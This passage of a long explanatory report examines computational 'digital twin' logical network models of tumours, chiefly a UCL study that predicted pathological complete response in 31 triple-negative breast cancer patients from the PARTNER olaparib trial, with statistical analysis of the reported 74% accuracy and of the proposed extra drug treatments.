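To check whether such settings capture real differences between tumours, Clarke and colleagues tested several of their predictions by disabling genes in cells and then irradiating them. They expected the loss of a repair protein called 53BP1 to make one of two cancer cell lines more sensitive to radiation, but it sensitised both. They correctly predicted that losing another repair protein, ATM, would sensitise all the cancer cell lines they tested, but they did not predict that it would also sensitise healthy cells. In these tests, the model was better at picking out useful targets than at predicting which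 cells they would affect.

### Missing genes and mutations of unknown effect

Clarke and colleagues represent healthy lung cells with the same network as tumour cells, but without the cancer-driving mutations. Patient B's tumour must have some fault, because it is a cancer. But if the network has no node for the gene responsible, the modeller cannot enter the mutation, and B's twin behaves exactly like the twin of a healthy cell. Any treatment that kills one then also kills the other.

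They chose the network's genes partly by looking at the mutations in the cell lines they planned to study. This kept the network small enough to understand but left out some known types of lung cancer, such as those driven by the gene ALK. A network designed around its own test cases will cover them better than new ones. If the UCL team chose its genes by looking at the 31 PARTNER patients, the next 31 patients could have more mutations that the network lacks.

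Other mutations are in genes that do have a node, but their effects are unknown. Clarke and colleagues entered a mutation only if a database listed it as a driver of cancer or if the gene was completely deleted. This avoids filling the model with guesses, but treats every unstudied mutation as harmless. Software can estimate how badly a mutation is likely to disrupt a protein. *MutationAssessor in cBioPortal* recommends using its own scores for this, but as hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

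A modeller could also run the twin with each unclear mutation entered both ways. Three such mutations would give eight versions of the twin. If all eight predicted the same outcome, the uncertainty would not matter for that patient. If the predictions differed, the doctor would know which mutation to investigate.

Even a well-studied mutation may only weaken a gene. Two of the lung cancer lines had mutations in ATM, so the usual procedure would fix ATM at 0, and disabling it would then change nothing in the model. In the laboratory, however, disabling ATM made both lines more sensitive to radiation, so the mutated gene must still have been partly active. The team therefore treated ATM in these lines as weakened. That correction is sensible, but the team made it after seeing the experimental result, and a new patient would have no such experiment.

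BRCA mutations raise the same problem. *Semi-mechanistic efficacy model for PARP + ATR inhibitors* covers nine triple-negative breast tumours grown in mice, three of them with BRCA mutations. The PARP inhibitor talazoparib made two of these three regress completely. To reproduce this, the modellers set the loss of the relevant repair route at more than 80% in those two tumours and lower in the third. They got these values by fitting the model to each tumour's response, and could not have got them just from knowing that the tumours had BRCA mutations.

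Logical models can represent partial loss of function to some extent. *BioLQM* describes a software toolkit for these models that offers two alternatives to fixing a node at one value. The user can restrict the node's range, for instance to 0 or 1 when it could otherwise reach 3. The user can also remove a single regulator, which suits a mutation that stops a protein responding to one signal. Both options still require knowing how much function the mutated gene has kept.

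Because the settings are coarse, two tumours with the same altered nodes also get the same twin. This could easily happen in TNBC, where most tumours have a mutation in the gene TP53 and few other genes are mutated in a large share of patients. If two patients with the same digital twin received the same treatment and had different results, the program would be wrong about at least one of them, however good its rules were.

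Expression data would distinguish more patients, but using them requires a cut-off for what counts as low. Clarke and colleagues set one when they looked for lung cancer patients who might benefit most from radiotherapy. They had used their model to identify 19 genes whose loss should make tumours sensitive to radiation. They counted a gene as low if its expression was in the bottom 10% of patients or its copy number in the bottom 5%. Among patients who received radiotherapy, those with at least one low gene had a death rate about 42% lower than the others (P = 0.03). There was no significant difference among patients who did not have radiotherapy. The result gives some support to treating low expression like a weakened node, although the team did not run a separate simulation for each patient. The cut-off also depends on who else is in the dataset, so the same measurement could count as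 low in one hospital and normal in another.

### Two earlier ways to personalise a logical model

Researchers built patient-specific logical models of tumours well before the UCL study. In *Patient-specific Boolean models of signalling networks guide personalised treatments*, Montagud and colleagues (2022) used a network of 133 nodes, each either on or off. They used the molecular profiles of prostate tumours to tailor the network to 488 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. In each patient's model, they switched 16 possible drug targets on or off, including AKT, which carries growth signals, and AR, the receptor for male hormones.

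The researchers explored one version of the network, a model of the prostate cancer cell line LNCaP, much more thoroughly. They switched its nodes on or off, singly and in pairs, to produce 32,258 variants. They also swapped AND and OR throughout its logical rules, and its behaviour hardly changed. This eases the worry that a single mistaken rule could spoil the predictions.

Experiments on real cells supported part of the work. ecancer's *Virtual patient surrogates can personalise cancer treatments* reports that blocking the targets the model had identified affected the growth and survival of cell lines to different degrees. But the 488 patients were records in a database, and none of them received a treatment that the models had suggested. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence for the general network than for each patient's settings.

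In *Patient‐specific logic models of signaling pathways from screenings on cancer biopsies*, Eduati and colleagues (2020) personalised their models by testing drugs on living cells from patients' pancreatic tumours. They measured how strongly each drug activated caspase-3, an enzyme that helps carry out programmed cell death. For each patient, they then adjusted the strengths of the links in a logical model until it reproduced the patient's results. A biopsy supplies too few cells to test every drug, so they used the fitted model to simulate 12 new single treatments and 174 combinations for each patient.

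The team also estimated the uncertainty of each prediction by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the model to get a range of predictions for each treatment. They kept only the 57 of 186 treatments whose predicted effects clearly differed between patients. Some of the other 129 may work equally well in everyone, while others had prediction ranges too wide to tell patients apart. A twin with settings fixed by mutations gives a single answer each time, so its user cannot see this uncertainty unless the modeller deliberately varies the settings.

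Testing living cells also avoids the problem of unknown mutations, because it measures the cells' response directly, whatever the cause. But the laboratory needs fresh tissue and must test it outside the body, without the patient's immune system or blood supply. Genetic data are much easier to obtain and store. A research team can build a twin from a saved DNA sequence years after a trial has ended and compare the twin's prediction with what happened to the patient, as the UCL team did with PARTNER.

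### Whether "twin" is the right word

Researchers disagree about what makes a model a digital twin. A strict definition requires a twin to change as the patient does. *Exploring approaches for predictive cancer patient digital twins* describes a planned system that starts from a patient's initial data, suggests which new data to collect and when, and updates itself with the results. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* similarly contrasts twins that take in new observations with predictions based on data collected once, at diagnosis. Some existing models meet this standard or come close. For instance, Christenson, Wu and Hormuth (2025), in *Personalizing Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Regimens for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, fitted their twins to repeated MRI scans.

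A looser definition of a digital twin requires only that the model represent a particular patient. *Refining treatment strategies for non-small cell lung cancer lacking actionable mutations* applies the term to mathematical models of tumour growth calibrated with one person's data. *Virtual Clinical Trials of BMP4 Differentiation Therapy*, on a type of brain cancer, describes a twin as a system of equations that encodes what biologists already know about how the tumour's cells interact.

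The UCL models seem to be twins only in the looser sense, since neither press account mentions a second sample or an update during treatment. Other researchers who set up logical networks for individual patients have used the word more cautiously. Arnau Montagud told the journal eLife that digital twins were a "dream" that more complex models and data might eventually make possible, and ecancer quotes Montagud's co-author Laurence Calzone calling their models "incremental steps" towards them.

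The difference between the definitions matters if a tumour gains a new mutation during treatment. Suppose Patient A starts chemotherapy with a PARP inhibitor, and A's twin, with H at 0, predicts that the tumour will die. A few weeks later, some of the cells gain a second BRCA2 mutation that restores the protein. Doctors have seen this in patients taking these drugs. H returns to 2 in those cells, so U reaches only 1 and they survive, but a twin that still uses the first biopsy would keep predicting that the tumour will die.

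If doctors took a second biopsy and found the new mutation, the modeller could set H to 2 and run the program again within moments. The twin would then correctly predict that the PARP inhibitor will fail in the cells with that mutation. But the biopsy needle might miss those cells, and a tumour that contains cells with and without the mutation needs a separate twin for each kind.

Studies suggest that such changes are a concern in TNBC. Eyal-Lubling and colleagues found that tumours grown in mice could become more or less sensitive to olaparib after chemotherapy. A clinical trial called AMTEC is collecting the kind of data a strict twin would need. According to *Utilizing cohort-level and individual networks to predict best response*, the trial gives olaparib and the immunotherapy drug durvalumab to people with metastatic TNBC and no BRCA mutation. The researchers take repeated tumour and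 blood samples to detect resistance as it develops.

Updating can also improve predictions about the rest of the body. *Mapping the future of medicine through digital twins* describes a model that uses blood counts to predict the harmful effects of two drugs in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Its predictions became more accurate as new blood results came in.

### What a model of tumour cells leaves out

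Khusainov warns that the word "twin" should not suggest that the computer takes account of everything about the patient's body and treatment. Neither press account lists what the program omits, but Clarke and colleagues say their lung model leaves out the tumour's surroundings, most effects of metabolism, and the timing of radiation doses.

Immune cells would probably be the most important omission in TNBC, because patients with very high numbers of them did much better in PARTNER. A network containing only cancer cells also cannot represent the effect of pembrolizumab, which acts on immune cells. The modelling method can include immune cells. *Localized immune surveillance of primary melanoma in the skin* used BMA to build a network of melanoma cells and the immune cells around them.

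A twin of the tumour also doesn't include the patient's liver or kidneys. Doctors choose the dose of carboplatin based on how well the patient's kidneys clear it, and they may delay or reduce later doses if blood counts fall too low. Two patients with genetically identical tumours could therefore receive quite different amounts of the drug, even though their twins received the same simulated treatment.

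Simulated drugs also block their targets more completely and selectively than real ones. Fixing a node at 0 blocks the target completely in every cell for as long as the simulation runs. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that real drugs against MYC, one of their most promising targets, would probably be less effective than the total loss they simulated. Many drugs also affect several other proteins, which can strengthen their effect on the tumour or harm healthy tissue. A twin may therefore predict that blocking a protein would eliminate the cancer when no drug can block it that thoroughly at a dose the patient can tolerate.

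## How well the twins predicted results in 31 patients

The twins leave out immune cells, drug doses and the rest of the body, but they could still predict well if the parts they include usually decide the outcome. To test whether they do, Fisher's team compared their predictions with the results of 31 patients in PARTNER. The trial's records suit this test because it assigned treatments at random. In ordinary practice, doctors often give stronger treatment to the patients they worry about most, so a model can seem to predict a drug's effect when it is really reflecting the doctors' choices.

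### Who took part and what they received

People could join PARTNER if they were aged 16 to 70, were fit enough for chemotherapy, and had a tumour or affected lymph node at least 10 mm across. Every patient had a test for inherited BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, and the investigators analysed patients with and without these mutations separately. The larger group, without the mutations, had 559 patients in the trial's two main arms. Their median age was 49, and in about a third the cancer had reached the lymph nodes in the armpit.

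In each of the first four three-week cycles, everyone received carboplatin on day 1 and paclitaxel on days 1, 8 and 15. Patients in the olaparib arm also took 150 mg of olaparib twice a day from day 3 to day 14. They did not take it during the later anthracycline cycles.

Patients started olaparib two days after carboplatin because both drugs harm the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Earlier trials had to reduce the doses when they combined the two. *Neoadjuvant PARP inhibitor scheduling in BRCA1 and BRCA2 related breast cancer* (Abraham, Oplustil O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the animal experiments behind the delay. In rat bone marrow, the DNA damage from carboplatin had almost disappeared after 48 hours, but in a patient's tumour grown in mice, it was still increasing at 72 hours. Waiting two days therefore gave the marrow time to recover, while the tumour was still vulnerable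 when olaparib began to block its DNA repair.

PARTNER initially had a third arm, in which patients started olaparib two days before chemotherapy. The investigators dropped this schedule partway through on the advice of an independent committee. The main results compare the delayed schedule with chemotherapy alone. Event-free survival is the share of patients who were alive at three years without a relapse or a second cancer.

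| Patients | Measure | With olaparib | Chemotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inherited BRCA mutation | pCR | 141 of 276 (51.1%) | 140 of 267 (52.4%) |
| | Event-free survival | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| | Overall survival | 90.3% | 87.2% |
| Inherited BRCA mutation | pCR | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 30 of 43 (69.8%) |
| | Event-free survival | 96.4% | 80.1% |
| | Overall survival | 100% | 88.2% |

In patients without a BRCA mutation, olaparib made no detectable difference to any of these measures. Abraham and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise in pCR from 50% to 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9.7 percentage points to a rise of 7.0, which rules out a 15-point rise.

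Olaparib had side effects. Just over half of the patients who took it needed a red blood cell transfusion during treatment, compared with 30% of the others. Doctors also changed or skipped at least one dose of paclitaxel because of toxicity for 52% of patients in the olaparib arm and 36% in the other arm.

### Better survival without more complete responses

Among patients with a BRCA mutation, olaparib did not raise the pCR rate either, but those who took it did better afterwards. One of the 39 patients in the olaparib arm relapsed, developed a second cancer or died, compared with nine of the 45 who had chemotherapy alone. Six patients died, all in the chemotherapy-alone group.

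pCR also told doctors little about these patients' later health. Event-free survival at three years was 89% in those with pCR and 87% in those without. In the larger group the figures were 90% and 70%.

Abraham and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that some cancer cells still present at surgery could no longer grow or spread, although pathologists could see them. They also suggest that olaparib may have had a larger effect on tiny deposits of cancer elsewhere in the body. pCR concerns only the breast and the nearby lymph nodes, so it would miss such an effect.

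The survival difference depends on only ten events, and the trial stopped recruiting these patients early on the committee's advice because a gain in pCR had become unlikely. Olaparib had also become available after surgery for BRCA carriers with remaining cancer, which would have made any later comparison of survival harder to interpret. Relapse-free survival, a narrower measure that leaves out second cancers, was higher with olaparib (96% against 88%), but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.20). The investigators found four earlier studies on whether pCR predicts survival in BRCA carriers. Two also found no clear link, while the other two found one.

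If the survival benefit is real, even a perfect model of pCR could lead doctors to the wrong treatment. For these BRCA carriers, it would have predicted slightly fewer complete responses with olaparib than without, so a doctor using it to choose between the two treatments would have had no reason to add olaparib.

The pCR results also fit poorly with a model based on synthetic lethality, which implies that olaparib should clear more of these tumours. BRCA carriers in PARTNER had a higher pCR rate than other patients (67% against 52%), but olaparib did not raise it further. Perhaps carboplatin had already killed most of the cells that olaparib could have killed. The group was too small to exclude a moderate benefit, since the confidence interval for olaparib's effect runs from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 15. Still, a network that predicted pCR with olaparib for nearly every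 BRCA carrier would have been wrong for about a third of them.

Timing seems to matter too. Of the 22 BRCA carriers who started olaparib before chemotherapy, nine relapsed, developed a second cancer or died, and three-year event-free survival was 67%. They took the same drugs at the same doses as the patients who did so well. In a follow-up experiment on cells with a BRCA1 mutation, giving olaparib first left fewer cells copying their DNA, the phase when carboplatin does most harm. The schedule comparison was unplanned and the group was very small. But a network whose final state depends only on which drugs are switched on would predict the same result for both schedules.

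### What the team simulated

The 31 patients make up about 4% of the 759 whom PARTNER assigned to a treatment, including those assigned to the dropped schedule. Neither press account explains how the team chose them, which treatment each received or whether any had an inherited BRCA mutation. The trial stored tumour tissue from every patient but collected fresh tissue only at some hospitals, so practical limits may have affected which patients the team chose.

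The choice of patients could affect the accuracy. A tumour with no mutations in the genes the network covers gets the same twin as a healthy cell, as Patient B's did in the earlier example. If the team left out such patients, the program would do better on the 31 than on the next patients at a clinic. It would also matter if most of the 31 were BRCA carriers, because pCR did little to predict their survival.

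Healthcare Today reports that the team ran each twin under three conditions: no treatment, chemotherapy alone, and chemotherapy with olaparib. The untreated run is a basic check, because a real breast cancer does not vanish by itself, so a twin that dies without drugs must have a mistake in its rules or settings. It also gave the team a baseline for measuring a drug's effect.

Each patient had received only one treatment, so the team could check only one of the two treated runs against the patient's result. If a patient had chemotherapy alone, nobody knows whether olaparib would have changed the outcome.

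The unchecked runs could still be useful when taken together. Suppose the 31 patients had no BRCA mutations, and the twins predicted pCR for 15 of them with chemotherapy alone and 22 with olaparib. That would be a rise of 23 percentage points, far above 7 points, the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval. The model would then be overstating the effect of olaparib, even if most of its checked predictions were right. The press accounts do not give these totals.

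They also do not explain how the team decided that a simulated tumour had responded. A run ends with a level for each node, but pCR is a yes or a no, so the team needed a rule for turning the levels into a yes or a no. Suppose a network has nodes for cell death and proliferation, each with levels from 0 to 3. The table applies three plausible rules to three imaginary tumours.

| Levels after treatment | Response if death is higher than proliferation | Response if death is 3 | Response if proliferation is 0 |
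|---|---|---|---|
| Death 3, proliferation 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Death 2, proliferation 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Death 2, proliferation 1 | yes | no | no |

Under the first rule, every tumour counts as a response, and under each of the other two, only one does. The network is the same under all three rules, so the accuracy of a model like this depends on the translation rule as well as the biology.

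The UCL program seems to grade responses on a scale. Healthcare Today reports that extra treatment might have improved the outcome for 12 patients but would probably have produced pCR in only 10, a distinction that a program limited to yes or no could not make. If so, someone had to decide how strong a simulated response must be to count as pCR, which is hard to determine from biology alone if the network represents only one typical cell.

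Some wrong predictions may not be caused by errors in the network. If a patient stopped treatment early or missed doses, a prediction that the tumour would clear could count as wrong even if a full course would have cleared it.

### What 74% correct means

An accuracy of 74% in 31 patients must mean 23 correct predictions and eight wrong ones, since 22 correct would be 71% and 24 would be 77%. The statistics that follow are this report's own calculations from the counts in the press accounts, not the UCL team's results.

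Khusainov points out that in such a small test, each patient noticeably changes the percentage. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions in small samples, runs from about 57% to 86%. So even if the 31 patients were representative of similar patients, the program's accuracy in a large group could be little better than a coin toss or high enough to interest many doctors.

The twins' accuracy should also be compared with what someone could achieve without them. Khusainov describes the 13 patients for whom the team sought extra treatments as the cases without a complete response. If those 13 were all the patients without pCR, the other 18 had it. Someone who predicted pCR for everyone would then have been right for 18 of the 31 patients, or 58%, without any genetic data. PARTNER's overall results would have been a reason to make that guess, because slightly more than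 half of all patients had pCR.

The twins beat the simple guess by five patients. A program with a true accuracy of 58% would get 23 or more of the 31 right by luck about 4.8% of the time. That is just below the usual 5% limit for statistical significance, but this test counts only results in the program's favour. An exact two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely bad results, gives about 7%.

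That test treats the accuracy of guessing pCR for everyone as a fixed standard, although the guess and the twins were applied to the same patients. A paired test is more suitable. It uses only the patients for whom the two predictions differ, which are those the twins predicted would not have pCR. The twins were right about five more of these patients than they got wrong, but the P value depends on the separate numbers. It is 0.06 if they were right about five and wrong about none, and 0.38 if they were right about 13 and wrong about eight. No possible combination brings it below 0.05, so the test does not firmly establish that the twins are more accurate than the guess.

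The twins' predictions may still be informative. Predicting pCR for everyone never identifies a patient who needs something more, while the twins must have identified at least five. Unrelated predictions with the same number of predicted failures would match the outcomes this well at most 1.4% of the time (Fisher's exact test), however the eight errors were split between missed failures and false alarms. So if the patients' results did not influence the model, the twins probably detected something real about which tumours respond.

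The twins would look considerably better if there were actually 15 patients without pCR and the team sought treatments for only 13 of them. Predicting pCR for everyone would then be right for 16 of the 31 patients, or 52%, and a program with that accuracy would get 23 or more right less than 1% of the time.

Neither press account gives the number of the eight errors that involved patients with pCR. The table shows the results if that number was zero, four or eight, assuming that 18 patients had pCR and 13 did not.

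| Where the eight errors fell | pCR patients predicted correctly | Other patients predicted correctly | Predictions of pCR that were right | Predictions of failure that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in patients without pCR | 18 of 18 | 5 of 13 | 18 of 26 | 5 of 5 |
| Four in each group | 14 of 18 | 9 of 13 | 14 of 18 | 9 of 13 |
| All in patients with pCR | 10 of 18 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 21 |

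These three programs would all be 74% accurate, but doctors could use them for different things. If the program in the top row predicted failure, doctors would have a strong reason to try another treatment, but it would miss most patients who needed one. The program in the bottom row would identify everyone whose treatment was going to fail. It would also wrongly predict failure for eight patients who were going to have pCR anyway, and extra drugs could harm them for no gain. Khusainov says future tests should report which errors the program makes and how much they would matter for the choice of treatment.

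An accuracy of 74% would be useful if further testing confirmed it, because pCR is hard to predict. Someone who predicted pCR for the PARTNER patients with very high numbers of immune cells, and no pCR for the rest, would have been right only about 55% of the time.

A study would need about 70 patients to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 74% from one of 58%. Measuring the accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 300 patients. Tests of that size are possible. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (Geras, 2026) evaluated a different kind of pCR model on 1,412 patients from nine groups.

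Errors in predicting pCR also weaken any forecast of survival. Suppose the errors were evenly split, and each patient's chance of event-free survival was 90% with pCR and 70% without it, as in PARTNER's larger group. The average chance would then be about 86% for patients the twins expected to have pCR and 76% for the others. That is a gap of about ten percentage points, compared with 20 when patients are grouped by the pathologist's result. For BRCA carriers, the gap between the twins' two groups could be close to zero.

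### Whether the patients' results shaped the model

All these calculations assume that the team did not use the 31 outcomes to build or adjust the program. A model adjusted to fit a group of patients will usually look more accurate on them than on other patients. PARTNER's main pCR results came out in 2024, more than two years before the twins paper, so the outcomes existed well before the team reported its predictions. Neither press account says whether the modellers looked at those outcomes, or whether they fixed the network and the rule for response before comparing predictions with results.

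The 31 outcomes would be a fair test if the team tuned the breast cancer network only to laboratory experiments, as it did with its leukaemia and lung cancer networks, and then applied it unchanged to the patients. The test would be less fair if the team corrected rules after seeing which patients the program got wrong. Choosing the cut-off for pCR after seeing the outcomes would also make the program look more accurate, even if the network stayed the same.

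To calculate the effect of choosing a cut-off when a model has no predictive ability, suppose it gives each of the 31 patients a different random score. Its makers then look at the outcomes and choose the cut-off that gives the most correct predictions. They can always get 18 right by setting the cut-off so low that the model predicts a response for every patient. Usually they can do a little better, and on average the best cut-off gives 19.5 correct predictions, or 63%.

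Such a program would reach 23 correct predictions only about 4% of the time, so choosing one cut-off is unlikely to explain the twins' result. But the risk of a good result by chance grows quickly with the number of choices. If the makers could pick the best of ten unrelated scores, each with its own best cut-off, they would have about a one in three chance of reaching 23 or more. The levels in a logical network allow fewer cut-offs than this example assumes, which lowers the risk, but a large network has many nodes and rules that a modeller could change.

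The 74% accuracy is weak evidence that the team did not fit the model closely to these patients. The group's lung cancer network matched 91% of the experiments used to tune it, and a team free to adjust dozens of rules could probably have got more than 23 of 31 patients right. The evidence is only weak because the biology limits which rules a modeller can defend, and no adjustment of the rules can separate patients whose twins are identical.

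Testing the twins on a second group of patients would settle the matter more directly, but neither press account mentions such a test. Neither reports laboratory tests of the breast cancer model like those Clarke and colleagues ran on irradiated lung cancer cells. Khusainov cautions that the program may not be as accurate at another hospital, in other patients or with other drugs. *Theranostic Imaging Agents*, a review that covers digital twins in cancer care, makes the more general point that internal checks alone cannot show that a twin captures the course of a patient's disease.

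Researchers can also run a stricter test on a finished trial by hiding its outcomes from the modellers. Cambridge Enterprise's *Independent test shows Concr’s 'digital twins' predict whether chemotherapy will control* (2026) describes one such test in pancreatic cancer. The company Concr made its predictions without seeing the patients' outcomes, and researchers in Toronto then scored them against the trial's results.

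## The additional treatments the twins proposed

Fisher's team used the twins to look for an extra drug that might have changed the result for the 13 patients who had not responded fully, because a prediction that chemotherapy will fail is of little use to a doctor who has nothing else to offer.

### How the search works

The modeller starts with the twin of a tumour that survives the standard drugs and leaves those drugs switched on. They fix the node of one possible drug target at 0, run the network again and record whether the simulated tumour dies. They then restore the node and do the same for each remaining candidate. If no single drug is enough, they can fix two or three nodes at once. Neither press account describes the UCL search in this much detail, but Clarke and colleagues searched their lung cancer network this way.

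The number of runs grows quickly with the size of the combinations. *n* targets form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so 50 targets give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. At one second per run, a computer would finish the pairs in about 20 minutes and the triples in about five and a half hours. A laboratory would have to test each combination on living cells at several doses, and a biopsy does not provide nearly enough cells for that. Clarke and colleagues had 95 targets, which form 4,465 pairs. They assessed about 66,000 combinations across different cell lines, with radiotherapy included.

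Clarke and colleagues score each run by subtracting the level of cell death from the level of proliferation, so a lower score is better. They credit a pair of drugs only with its improvement over the better of the two drugs alone. If a tumour scores 2 with drug X, 1 with drug Y and −1 with both, the pair improves on Y alone by 2. If Y alone had also scored −1, adding X would achieve nothing. Without this rule, a single effective drug could make all 94 pairs that contain it look effective.

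They also ran the search on simulated healthy cells, because a drug that kills every cell is useless as a treatment. Single drugs generally harmed the healthy cells more than the cancer cells. The drug pairs with the strongest average effect blocked two growth pathways, AKT and MAPK, but they also harmed healthy cells. Neither press account says whether the UCL team compared its twins with a model of healthy breast tissue.

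### Proposals for 12 of the 13 patients

Healthcare Today reports that the search turned up at least one further targeted treatment with a chance of helping in 12 of the 13 cases. The twins predicted pCR with the added treatment for ten of these patients. Both figures are predictions, as Khusainov stresses, because no patient received any of these extra treatments as part of the study.

Neither press account names a target or drug or describes an individual patient's case, so it is unclear how many of the 12 could have taken the proposed treatment. A simulation can block a node even if no drug can do so in people. Clarke and colleagues, for example, found that blocking the protein MYC was one of their most promising options, but no regulator has approved a MYC inhibitor.

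The phrase "at least one" also does not specify how many options each twin produced. A doctor could discuss two or three with a patient, but a list of 80 would need to be ranked, and the ranking might matter more than the search.

The search apparently found nothing that helped the thirteenth patient, and the accounts do not explain why. The tumour may have been resistant to every drug the team simulated, or the team may not have tried large enough combinations. In the invented repair network, Patient B's tumour survived chemotherapy with either extra drug and died only with both, so a search that added one extra drug at a time would have found nothing for B. The team's network might also have lacked the gene that kept the thirteenth tumour alive.

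If the 13 were all the patients without pCR, and all ten predictions had come true, 28 of the 31 patients (90%) would have had pCR instead of 18 (58%). That gain of 32 percentage points would be larger than the 27 points that carboplatin added in the BrighTNess trial, and about twice what PARTNER's investigators had hoped for from olaparib. Choosing a drug for each patient could in principle work better than giving everyone the same one. But real drugs rarely work as thoroughly as simulated ones, so the true gain would probably be smaller.

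The proposals are also evidence about the program's eight wrong predictions. An extra drug can turn failure into pCR only in a twin that predicts failure with the standard drugs, so the twins of the ten patients with a newly predicted pCR must have predicted failure with those drugs alone. The same presumably goes for the two patients whose simulated tumours fell short of pCR even with the extra drug. If the 13 were all the patients without pCR, the twins had correctly predicted failure for at least 12 of them. At least seven of the eight errors were therefore predictions of failure for patients who went on to have pCR.

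On that reading, the twins predicted failure for 19 or 21 patients and were wrong about seven or eight of them. A clinic that gave an extra drug to all 19 or 21 would have given it unnecessarily to more than a third. The inference does not hold if the team searched only for patients whose failure the twins had predicted correctly, because the 13 might then not include every patient without pCR.

### Why a search also finds the model's mistakes

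Every model has some wrong rules, and a wrong rule can make a useless drug look effective. The more options a team tries, the more likely it is to come across such a drug.

If a team tries 100 ineffective options on one twin, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking effective in the model, the team will get five false leads on average. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

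With 50 useless options, the chance of at least one false lead is still 92%. A team that ran this search for 13 patients would expect to find a "treatment" for 12 of them, the same number the UCL team reported. The numbers in this example are invented, so the match doesn't suggest that the twins' proposals are wrong. But a search can produce a result like 12 out of 13 even if none of the proposals would work, so the count alone is not evidence that they would.

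In a real network the mistakes are not independent. Suppose again that cells have a third repair route that the modellers left out. Every drug that shuts down the PARP route, directly or through another protein, would then appear to kill the cell in the twin of a tumour without homologous recombination, so one omission would produce a group of false leads. Because the twins share the same general rules, the same false lead could also turn up in many patients, and it would be no more credible for being repeated.

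### Filtering the proposals

A search that makes many mistakes can still save a great deal of work. Suppose ten pairs of drugs out of 1,000 would really work against a certain tumour. The model recognises 80% of the working pairs and wrongly approves 5% of the others. A laboratory then tests the approved pairs on living cells, with the same error rates. On average, the numbers would be:

| Stage | Pairs that work | Pairs that do not | Share that work |
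|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After the search | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After the laboratory test | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

Although a doctor who prescribed a pair straight from the search would be wrong six times out of seven, a laboratory could use the search to cut the number of pairs it tests from 1,000 to fewer than 60 and would still find most of the good ones.

The second step works this well only if the laboratory's mistakes have different causes from the model's. Tests on living cells meet that condition fairly well, because the cells contain any repair routes the modellers left out.

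Checking proposals against known biology is a weaker filter. An expert can reject a proposal that depends on an implausible link, but has usually learned from the same kind of papers that supplied the rules and may share their errors. Olaparib had a convincing biological rationale in TNBC, yet in PARTNER it did not help patients without inherited BRCA mutations.

For breast cancer, researchers have two kinds of living material that closely resemble a patient's own tumour. One is the organoid, a tiny cluster of cells grown in a laboratory from the patient's tissue. Krigel (2026) reports in *Can Mini Organs Help Predict Breast Tumors’ Response to Therapy?* that organoids at the University of California, San Francisco, mimicked tumours' responses to treatment. However, organoids do not reproduce everything about a tumour. The underlying study, *Biomarker-guided responses in patient-derived organoids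 predict effective therapies in breast cancer*, began with 23 gene-expression markers from a large clinical trial. Its researchers kept only nine, after dropping those they could not detect in organoids and some proprietary ones.

The other kind is a piece of the tumour growing in a mouse. Shea, Eyal-Lubling and colleagues found that such tumours can predict how patients will respond to drugs if the patients have not yet had treatment when the tumours are taken. Jean Abraham, first author of the main PARTNER papers, co-wrote the study. But growing a tumour in mice can take months, and neoadjuvant treatment lasts only about five months, so the method is better suited to checking the program's proposals in general than to deciding how to treat the next patient.

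### How such proposals have fared in the laboratory

Judging a search requires knowing how many of its proposals worked and how many working treatments it missed. Folkesson, Sakshaug and colleagues (2023) examined both on a small scale in *Synergistic effects of complex drug combinations in colorectal cancer cells*. Their logical network covered seven drugs, including olaparib and oxaliplatin, a platinum drug like carboplatin. Almost all of its nodes could only be on or off. The team first adjusted the network in 13 steps to match experiments on one line of colorectal cancer cells, HCT-116. The adjusted network correctly classified 19 of the 21 possible drug pairs as synergistic or not.

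The team then simulated all 35 triples without further changes to the network. A triple counted as synergistic if it worked better than any one or two of its drugs. The model predicted synergy for three triples. Each combined a PI3K inhibitor and a MEK inhibitor, which block growth signals, with a third drug: olaparib, oxaliplatin or 5-fluorouracil (5-FU), a common chemotherapy drug. In the network, only the full triples switched on BAX, a protein that triggers apoptosis. All three triples were synergistic in HCT-116 cells, though not at every dose.

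The team also tested five triples that the model had rejected. Two, picked at random, were not synergistic. The other three, chosen because biological reasoning suggested that they might work, were synergistic. Each of these three contained olaparib, 5-FU and a drug that blocks a growth or survival signal. In the model, 5-FU and the signal-blocking drug already caused damage beyond repair, and an on/off node could not represent the further damage that olaparib causes by blocking PARP. Folkesson and colleagues suggest representing such damage with several levels, as Fisher's group does for the nodes in its networks.

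Three correct proposals out of three is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team used a more lenient cut-off for synergy in triples than for pairs, and six of the eight triples it tested passed. If half of all triples would pass, three random picks would all succeed one time in eight. The team also tested the triples in the same cell line it had used to adjust the network, so the experiment did not test whether the proposals would work in another patient's tumour.

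Clarke and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on six lines of lung cancer cells. They disabled some 20,000 genes, one at a time, to find those whose loss made the cells more sensitive to radiation. Twelve of the genes they found were in their network, and the model had picked out nine of them. They did not count genes that the model picked out but the experiment failed to confirm, because large experiments of this kind often miss real effects. That concern is fair, but it means the score does not account for false positives, so a model that picked out every gene would have scored 12 out of 12.

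In a smaller experiment, the team examined five genes more closely, including ATM and 53BP1, for which the predictions were partly right. They could not test MYC, because the cells could not live without it. The model had predicted that losing the gene MET would make cancer cells more sensitive to radiation and protect healthy ones, but it did neither. The predictions matched the experiment better when the team considered only death from DNA damage, which has its own node in the network. That may well be the more suitable measure for radiation, but if the team chose it after seeing the results, the model had two chances to be right.

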